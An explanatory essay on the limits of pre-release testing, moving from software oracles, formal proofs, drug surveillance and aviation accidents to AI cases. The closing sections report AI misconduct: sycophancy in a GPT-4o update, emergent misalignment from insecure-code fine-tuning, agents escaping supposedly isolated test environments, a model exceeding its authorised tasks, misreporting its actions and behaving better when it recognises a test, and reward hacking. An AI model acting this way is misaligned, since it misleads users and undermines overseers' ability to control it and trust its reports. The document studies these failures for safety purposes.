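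Shipowners provide lifeboats because they already know that ships sink and people drown, so this safeguard depends on someone having identified the loss. For the boats to help, the crew must also recognise the danger while there is still time to launch them, and the boats must not create a worse danger.

The passenger ship *Eastland* shows how these last two conditions can fail. In July 1915 its owners added lifeboats and rafts, after the *Titanic* disaster had led to demands for more of them. The ship was already unstable, and the extra weight high up made it less stable. Later that month it rolled over beside its wharf in Chicago within minutes, before anyone could launch a boat, and 844 people died.

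For ozone, the first condition failed, because nobody in 1930 had identified the loss.

Some protections can work even if nobody has identified the specific harm they prevent. If refrigerator makers had kept the gas sealed in and recovered it before appliances were scrapped, very little chlorine from refrigerators would have reached the stratosphere, whatever people knew about ozone. AI researchers have tried something similar by limiting side effects in general. Such measures still require someone to guess the route by which harm would travel, here the gas escaping, and to persuade others to pay for blocking it. That would have been difficult in 1930, when toxicity tests had just given reassuring results. Keeping the gas contained would also have ruled out the later use of CFCs as aerosol propellants, which work by being released.

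## What testing before release can and cannot establish

A test can produce an effect that nobody predicted, while a hazard analysis contains only what the analysts thought of. If a refrigerant corrodes copper, the copper pipes in a test rig will corrode whether or not any engineer has considered the possibility. Testing might make up for missing concepts if the tests produce the harm and somebody recognises it.

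### Input, observation and oracle

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe testing as giving a system an input and observing its response. The input includes anything that can affect the system, such as its settings, as well as what the tester types. The tester can observe any measurable attribute that matters for the test, even the heat the system gives off. A test oracle then determines whether the response is acceptable. The oracle may be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program or a person looking at the screen. An evaluation of an AI system also has an input, an observed response and an oracle.

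Suppose a program squares numbers. A tester enters 3, the program prints 9, and the oracle accepts the result because 3² = 9. The program may also have taken an hour and drained the battery, but the oracle cannot detect either problem if the tester records only the printed number.

Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is really acceptable, so the squaring oracle is unsound if users cannot wait an hour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) questions whether there is a single right answer, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. An AirTag that reports its position passes the test of an owner looking for lost keys but fails that of a person the owner is stalking.

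### Two ways a test can miss a harm

A test can be incomplete because the harmful situation never arose, or because it arose and nothing in the test recorded or judged it. Suppose researchers give DDT to captive ducks and count only the deaths. If all the ducks are male, there will be no eggs, so the study cannot show whether DDT thins eggshells. Including females solves that problem, but they may lay thin-shelled eggs without any ducks dying. The researchers will then miss the harm, however many females they add, unless somebody thinks to examine the shells.

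Drug studies can also miss harms that doctors don't ask patients about. In 1997 Angel Montejo-González and colleagues reported on 344 Spanish patients taking antidepressants. Only 14% mentioned sexual problems without being asked, but 58% reported them when doctors asked directly. A trial that relied on volunteered complaints would have missed about three quarters of these cases, however many patients it enrolled. Some of the patients may have had such problems anyway, so the drugs may not have caused all of the reported cases.

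According to Barr and colleagues, researchers have spent nearly four decades studying how to generate test inputs automatically, but have paid much less attention to automating oracles. Better inputs reduce only the first kind of incompleteness.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a product goes through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

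(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/3,000 ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

If a product goes through n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Even a low bound allows for quite a lot of harm. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%, and a product with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

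The calculation covers only failures that somebody would have recognised. If testers recognise a fraction d of them, the probability that a trial produces a *recorded* failure is pd, so the 3,000 clean trials show only that

pd ≤ 0.1%, or p ≤ 0.1%/d.

If the testers would recognise one failure in ten, the bound rises to 1%. If they would recognise none, d is zero and the trials set no bound. Nobody can estimate d for a harm that no one has thought of.

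The bound also assumes that the technology will be used under conditions like those of the test. Suppose engineers drive an automated car on 3,000 trips in dry weather, but its buyers make one trip in 20 on snow, and the car fails on one in ten of those. Failures on snow alone then affect 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.5% of all trips, five times the bound of 0.1%. The bound may still be right for dry roads.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to overlook. If the 3,000 trials are 100 repetitions of each of 30 situations, and the product always behaves the same way in a given situation, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%.

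### Kinds of incident seen only once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often something entirely new will turn up while he was breaking codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has sorted 1,000 incidents into kinds, and 40 of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next incident belongs to a kind not yet seen, is

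40/1,000 = 4%.

An incident picked at random from the 1,000 in the record has a 4% chance of being the only one of its kind, because 40 incidents were of kinds that occurred once. If we treat that incident as the next to arrive and the other 999 as the record so far, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 4%.

This result gives a probability to kinds of event that nobody has described, so it offers some basis for deciding how much probability to set aside for them. But the 4% is a share of incidents and doesn't measure how bad they will be.

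The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the kinds. If the staff decide that 30 of the 40 singletons belong to kinds already on the list, the estimate falls to 1% even though the product is the same. The coders who turn patients' words into dictionary terms make such decisions every day.

An effect that nobody records cannot influence the estimate. A refrigerator maker's log from 1930 to 1970 might have listed leaks, burns and electric shocks, with each kind appearing at least twice. The estimated missing mass would then have been zero, even though CFCs were accumulating in the atmosphere.

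### Testing compilers against each other

Compilers translate source code into instructions for a processor. To test them, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. The outputs should all agree, so any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong, and the testers could detect this without knowing the correct output beforehand.

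"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing compilers with randomly generated programs, which led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly. The random programs hardly increased the proportion of the compilers' code that the existing test suites ran, yet they found bugs those suites had missed. The proportion of code that a test runs is therefore a poor measure of completeness, since a fault may appear only when steps that testers have already run separately are combined in an unusual way.

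Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing compilers' outputs would miss an error that all the compilers shared, although they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. The comparison also covers only the printed numbers, so every compiler could produce programs that waste electricity and still pass.

One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a mathematical proof that most of its steps preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six wrong translations in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. In one, a function that compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1 gave the wrong answer. Two more faults came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number.

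Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end, the part that rewrites programs to make them faster, of every other compiler they tested, but found none in CompCert's after about six CPU-years of testing. CompCert's middle end has been proved correct against a specification. A proof covers every program in its scope, so it leaves no cases unchecked for the property it establishes. Someone still has to choose the specification, which defines correct behavior for a proof as an oracle does for a test.

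kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar experiment from 2026, in which an AI agent attacked a file compression library written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the library's verified code. It found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory fault in the software that all Lean programs run on.

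One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged.

### Faults at the edge of a proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each system had a machine-checked proof. None of the bugs were in the protocols by which the servers agree with each other, although the researchers searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so finding no bugs in them is good evidence that the proofs worked there.

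The 16 bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. One server relied on the network delivering each message only once, but its network could duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

Another server crashed when a copy had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The code generated from the verified program had run out of one type of memory. The proof was correct, but it did not include the concept of memory.

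In a third system, IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out a repeated request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not think the property they had promised covered it. Both groups agreed about what the program did, but they disagreed about whether that behavior was acceptable.

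Three research prototypes cannot give a general rate of bugs, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. But their result resembles the one for CompCert, and newer cases fit the same pattern. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports a mismatch in Lean between the definition of a text operation and the compiled code that carries it out. In one extreme case, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole text. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, so the firm could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The false proof depended on trusting the compiler, an assumption that Lean lists on request.

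### A processor specification without timing

In January 2018 several research teams disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two processor weaknesses that let a program read data it should not have access to. Spectre affected processors from all the main manufacturers, and Meltdown affected nearly every Intel processor since 1995.

Chip designers and programmers share a specification called an instruction set architecture. It defines what each instruction does to the values in the processor and its memory, but generally not how long the instruction takes. Designers used that freedom to make chips faster. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks obtained secrets from differences in timing, so a processor could compute every value correctly and still leak them. In its first public statement, Intel described the affected devices as "operating as designed".

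Two processors can satisfy the same specification even if only one of them leaks information, so the leak cannot be defined in the specification's terms. This was incompleteness of the second kind. The timing differences occurred constantly on ordinary computers, and any tester could have measured them, but a test that compared only values would not detect them.

The missing concept was already known in another part of computer science. In 1996 Paul Kocher, who later helped to discover Spectre, had shown that the time a computer takes to do a calculation can reveal a secret key. Chip makers could have asked specialists in such attacks to review their designs, and several teams found the weaknesses independently in 2017. The case is therefore evidence against relying on the specification alone, but not against expert review.

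### Drug harms found after approval

Drug regulators keep looking for harm after a drug's release, so their records give some idea of how much testing before release misses. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of these drugs had a new safety event after approval, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals from the market.

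The Hospitalist notes that most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a reaction that occurs in none of 1,000 patients could still affect 0.3% of users, or 3,000 in every million. A reaction that takes a year to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

Newer studies of cancer drugs give higher figures, partly because they count more kinds of safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs that the FDA approved early, from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 69% later had a safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. Most of the actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, and only six drugs received a new boxed warning. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted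 Anticancer Agents* found at least one new boxed warning for 14 of 37 drugs. For 31 of the 37, the number of boxed warnings did not change after the fifth year, perhaps because use had by then revealed most of the serious harms or because fewer people were still looking for them.

*Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* describes a study of 382 drugs in which those approved through expedited pathways averaged 0.94 safety changes to their labels per year, compared with 0.68 for the others. Less testing before approval would explain the difference, but the two groups also differ in other ways, since expedited drugs tend to treat more serious diseases.

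None of these rates measures unanticipated harm directly, because a new warning may concern a risk that the manufacturer already suspected. Japanese risk management plans, which are written to anticipate harm, make it possible to roughly separate anticipated from unanticipated risks because they list known and potential risks separately. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* followed a set of these plans for eight years after approval, during which the number of known risks rose from 155 to 198. Of the 43 additions, 14 had been listed as potential risks and 29, about two thirds, had not. Some of the 29 may have arisen from newly approved uses of the drugs, since plans with additional approvals gained more entries.

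### The fuselage that should have flapped open

The sociologist John Downer thinks some accidents are unavoidable because tests rest on theories that may be wrong. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he calls an accident "epistemic" if it results from an engineering belief that was logical and well founded but false. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On April 28, 1988, about 5.5 metres of the upper fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane with everyone else alive.

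Boeing had designed the aluminium skin to fail safely. Strips called tear straps divided it into panels about 25 centimetres square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that the skin flapped open around one panel and let the air out gently. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches (about a metre) across two panels.

On early 737s, glue was meant to carry the load where sheets of skin overlapped. When the glue failed and salt water got in, the rivets carried the load instead, and small cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers call this multi-site damage. Such cracks can join suddenly, and on Flight 243 they ran past the straps. According to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, the designers had not originally accounted for this type of damage.

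*Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, records that several tests and the fleet's history "had seemed to validate" the belief that cracked skin would flap open and release cabin pressure safely. Because officials expected a flap to be obvious, they left the thin skin out of a programme of special inspections for ageing aircraft. The skin therefore missed one of the checks that might have shown the belief was false.

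Repeating a test on sound skin would not have helped, because the harm arose in skin with many small cracks. Engineers failed to sample that condition because of their theory. They thought the length of the longest crack was what mattered, so they had no reason to test for the others.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents, in which small, familiar failures combine by chance.

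| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is more likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Unlikely | Likely, until engineers correct the belief |
| Effect on established knowledge | Rarely challenges it | Challenges the way engineers design |

The official finding gives less support to the word "unavoidable". The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. The FAA's review adds that operators had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970. Boeing had recommended inspecting all of them, but the FAA required inspection of only some, which did not include the one that failed. One passenger had noticed a crack while boarding, and after the accident inspectors found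 bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet.

Downer replies that causes are nested and that American accident reports conventionally assign blame. He considers the most important cause to be the failure of the tear straps, which should have made the damage survivable even if every inspection missed it. He is right that better maintenance would not have made the belief about the straps true. But it would probably have prevented this accident, so Flight 243 is a better example of how tests can support a false belief than of an accident that nobody could avoid.

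Engineers have since turned multi-site damage into a design concept. US rules now require evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that widespread cracking will not occur within an aircraft's intended service life.

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues more broadly that tests and models have inherent limits, so undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessment. For example, testing alone cannot practically show that an aircraft system is as safe as regulators expect, with no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on theory, and the theory about the tear straps was wrong.

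### Unknown hazardous scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, requires developers to look for hazards they have not yet identified. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means preventing harm from vehicles whose parts all work as built. For example, a camera with no faults may still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic and electrical faults.

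The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: keep as large as possible | Area 2: test the scenario, then improve the function or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Area 4: no action needed until someone finds the scenario | Area 3: search for scenarios and estimate the remaining risk |

Nobody can test an area 3 scenario on purpose, because area 3 contains the hazardous scenarios that are still unknown. Developers search for them through long drives on public roads, randomly generated simulations and analysis of field data. When they find one, it moves to area 2, where they can deal with it. They also set a target for the remaining risk, argue from the evidence that they have met it, and keep watching for new hazards after release. The standard doesn't require them to show that area 3 is empty.

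Showing by test driving alone that automated cars are no more deadly than human drivers would take a very long time. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show this with 95% confidence. At the rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. A major software update could make much of that evidence out of date.

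ISO 21448 deals well with harmful situations that testers have not yet encountered, but it is less helpful when they encounter one and do not recognise it as harmful. Suppose a cautious automated car often brakes for no visible reason, and impatient drivers behind it overtake dangerously. If the developers log only collisions and near misses involving their own car, thousands of such drives will look safe. The standard also defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, so it would not count pedestrians' loss of privacy when the car films them.

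### What "complete" can mean

People can make a true claim that testing is complete if they state what it is complete relative to. Let I be a list of situations, M a model of how the system and its surroundings behave, and O a test oracle. Testing is complete relative to I, M and O if it establishes that

for every situation in I, O accepts the result, given M.

A model is necessary because nobody can try every situation. An engineer who tests a valve at 20 °C and 30 °C and then approves it for 25 °C relies on a model in which nothing unusual happens in between. In a software proof, the model includes the assumption that the compiler and processor work as described.

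| | List | Model | Oracle | Outside the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression theorem | All data under one gigabyte | Lean's software runs programs as defined | The output equals the original | Reading archive files |
| Boeing 737 skin | Cracks of up to 40 inches | The surrounding skin is sound | The skin flaps open safely | Many small cracks that join |
| CFC toxicity tests of 1930 | Chosen concentrations and exposure times | People meet the gas near an appliance | Animals stay healthy | Ozone |

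A claim of this kind can be very strong. The compression theorem covers far more files than anyone could test, and the faults in the archive reader do not contradict it. The claim about the 737 was weaker because it was wrong about older aircraft, on which the skin around a crack might not be sound.

People rarely state these conditions when they call something safe. According to a NASA memorandum, we ordinarily claim to know that many complex systems are safe, but when an expert challenges us, we readily admit to knowing very little about their safety. The memorandum reconciles the claim and the admission using epistemic contextualism, the view that what counts as knowing depends on the context. A passenger who says that an aircraft is safe may be leaving aside possibilities that an engineer has to consider. Writing down the list, the model and the oracle shows both of them which possibilities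 the tests covered.

The claim to have tested for every harm is different, because it would need an oracle that recognises every harm. The only such oracle is the imaginary one that Barr and colleagues use as a standard of comparison.

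## Harms of AI systems that testing missed or caught

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers set the weights indirectly, by writing a procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the program's output resembles example text or earns high scores. Testers of the finished model therefore examine behaviour that nobody designed part by part.

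### The design concepts of a trained model

The design record of such a model has four main parts. The architecture specifies how the weights turn an input into an output, and the training objective defines the score that training improves. The data are the texts and examples the model learns from. Many developers also write a description of how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec.

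OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company combines these parts. Its engineers start with a base model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. The model then writes answers to many prompts. A set of reward signals rates the answers on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

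A blueprint gives the size and material of every beam in a bridge, so an engineer can calculate the load at which a beam will bend. A language model's design contains nothing comparable from which to calculate its answer to someone who asks whether to quit their job. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) noted that designers often do not realise at first what their models can do. OpenAI's GPT-3 models became able to do arithmetic as they grew larger, although nobody had explicitly trained them to. Users of another system discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to their request improved its pictures.

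Strictly speaking, the design record may determine the model. Given the architecture, objective, data, starting weights and random choices, training is a calculation with one result, apart from small variations between computers. Similarly, the rules of the Game of Life are complete, but people usually have to run it to see what happens. Developers who run the training have a model to test, but they have not predicted its behaviour from the design.

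The training text also contains a word for nearly every harm that people have named, but whether a word is a design concept depends on its role in the record. "Flattery" in a novel in the training text is like "chlorine" in the refrigerant patent. Flattery is a design concept if the Model Spec lists it as something to avoid.

Developers may fail to anticipate a model's harmful behavior because they lack a concept for describing the harm, a measurement that would detect it, or a way to derive it from the design. They may also have made a false assumption about the test conditions.

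### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

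OpenAI had tested the update with sets of standard questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions of a product. The results on the standard questions generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' response over its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

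The A/B test could not have determined whether the update was too flattering, because it judged the update by users' approval, and people often approve of flattery. Enrolling more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together made its model more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

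Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w exceeds 0.5. If w starts at zero and each of three changes adds 0.2, the honest answer still leads by 0.76 to 0.58 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.74 to 0.68 after all three. Developers who tested the changes only one at a time would find nothing wrong.

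Sycophancy was already a known concept. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, had found it in five AI assistants and reported that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so it was a design concept. But OpenAI had no measurement of it, and has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

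### Insecure code and malicious answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In one example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a user said she had had enough of her husband, and the model suggested baking muffins laced with antifreeze. The model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

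The researchers found this by accident while studying how well models can describe themselves. The fine-tuned model rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100. When they asked it for a napalm recipe, it refused, so it might have passed a safety test made up of dangerous requests. The malicious answers appeared when the researchers asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

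Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various experimental results. The researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Asking before publication was sensible because people who know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. But the researchers rated surprise rather than making forecasts, so the survey does not establish that nobody could have worked out the effect beforehand.

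Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers when the requests were changed to ask for insecure code for educational purposes. By Padoa's method, the code alone cannot define the effect, because two training sets can contain the same code and differ in whether the model becomes misaligned. Describing the experiment as "training on insecure code" omits whether the user wanted the flaw, which matters to the result and could be read in the training data.

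### Rival explanations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trace the surprise to a gap between how people describe the training task, "producing insecure code", and how they describe its effect, "being generally evil". The OpenAI researchers looked for something inside the model to connect the two, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text.

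The researchers picked 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activity had increased after fine-tuning on bad advice, and from these the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named one of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made those answers rarer. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later linked such features in other models to web documents about villains and domination.

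If this explanation is right, a "persona" is an outside concept for the fine-tuning task, whose instructions and examples concern only code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in the model before fine-tuning, and measured how far it was from the average for the training examples. Questions closer to the average drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. They found no such trend when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, and concluded that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a persona.

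A defender of the persona explanation could reply that fine-tuning may strengthen a persona only partly, with more effect on questions that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues also report the correlation from each model's best layer, which makes the result look somewhat stronger, although they found the pattern across many layers. Their main result is about ranking questions for a model that is already misaligned, so it is weaker evidence about whether new training data will make a model misaligned.

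Fine-tuning data can cause misalignment without looking malicious. *Position* (2026), a critical paper on this line of research, describes a model fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. Another team had reported 4.0% for fine-tuning on insecure code. Screening the training data only for malicious content would have missed the aesthetic preferences.

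### Forecasting misalignment before training

By September 2026 researchers could partly predict such effects. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. They scored forecasters by how often a case where the misbehaviour did increase received a higher probability than a case where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The best of the leading AI models scored 0.65 when simply asked for forecasts. A system that combined an AI's reading of the data with a statistical formula fitted to earlier training runs scored 0.80.

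Those forecasts covered 16 known kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues measured the misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning models on sets of about 1,000 examples, so the results may not carry over to ordinary conversation or larger training runs. The researchers left unknown kinds of misbehaviour to future work.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in how misbehaviour spreads. Let p be the rate of unsafe answers on the subject of the training data, such as medicine, and q the rate on another subject, such as home repairs. Then approximately

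Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. When 50% of the medical answers are unsafe, the formula gives 31% for home repairs, and when 84% are unsafe it gives 50%.

For each pair of subjects, nearly the same line fitted five models of different sizes and makes. Changing common training settings moved a model along the line but hardly changed the slope. Adjusting only the last few layers made the slope shallower, so the same rate of unsafe medical answers came with less spread to the other subject. The line was less reliable for a model not used to fit it, accounting for a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. Researchers also have to measure both subjects to draw a line, so the method cannot reveal spread to a subject nobody has thought to test.

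In early 2025, researchers could have described in ordinary words a model that recommends poisoning people after being trained on insecure code, but they had no way to work out beforehand that this would happen.

### Test environments that were not isolated

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools, had reached external systems without authorisation during tests. The testers had assumed that the agents could not get out of the test environment.

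Anyone on the teams could have written down the assumption that the test environment was isolated, and it was false. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the assumption failed again on September 20, when an agent in an OpenAI training run meant to be offline reached a public chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them.

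### A fault that testing caught

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

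OpenAI already had the concepts it needed to find these faults. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), which describes the tests of GPT-6.1's predecessor, has sections on "Obeying Restrictions" and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". The company may have used different tests on GPT-6.1.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that GPT-6.1 had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. This trade-off makes the fault understandable in hindsight, but OpenAI still had to investigate its cause after it was found.

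On November 17 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, along with a lighter model called Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to the company's safety document, both models more often leave the obstacles they met out of reports on their work. This resembles one of GPT-6.1's faults, so a developer can measure and publicly disclose a problem and still release a model that has some of it. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers will underestimate its rate of misbehaviour, even when they are looking for the right thing.

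### Why known cases rarely involve a missing concept

| Case | Were there words for the harm beforehand? | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, in the Model Spec | A measurement of sycophancy |
| Insecure code | Yes, in ordinary language | A derivation, and perhaps a concept to explain the effect |
| Agents that got out | Yes, in ordinary language | A true assumption about isolation |
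| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, in existing tests | Nothing needed to find the fault, though its cause was unclear |

In all four cases, people could have stated the harm before it happened. The cases are therefore good evidence that developers can overlook harms they have words for, and better measurements or checking assumptions could have prevented some of these harms. Emergent misalignment is the best candidate for a missing concept, because researchers still disagree about whether they need the idea of a persona to explain it.

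These cases are poor evidence of how often people lack the concepts needed to recognise a harm, because a case becomes known only after somebody has recognised the harm. For the same reason, a refrigerator maker's incident log in 1960 would have contained no example of a missing concept. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so a harm that took as long to recognise as ozone loss would not have been recognised yet.

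The proportion of harms that tests caught is no more reliable. A company that quietly corrects a fault before release has little reason to announce it, and GPT-6.1 attracted attention partly because its launch was near. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. All four cases involve OpenAI's models, possibly because of how much OpenAI publishes and how closely the press follows it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it was still reviewing its newer models' behavior during testing, and Rai reports that it thought it might find more incidents.

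Records of ordinary use are less selective. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. One of the models, GPT-5.1, had a new form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers called it "calculator hacking" and showed that they could have found it before release by having the new model answer real users' earlier messages and auditing the replies.

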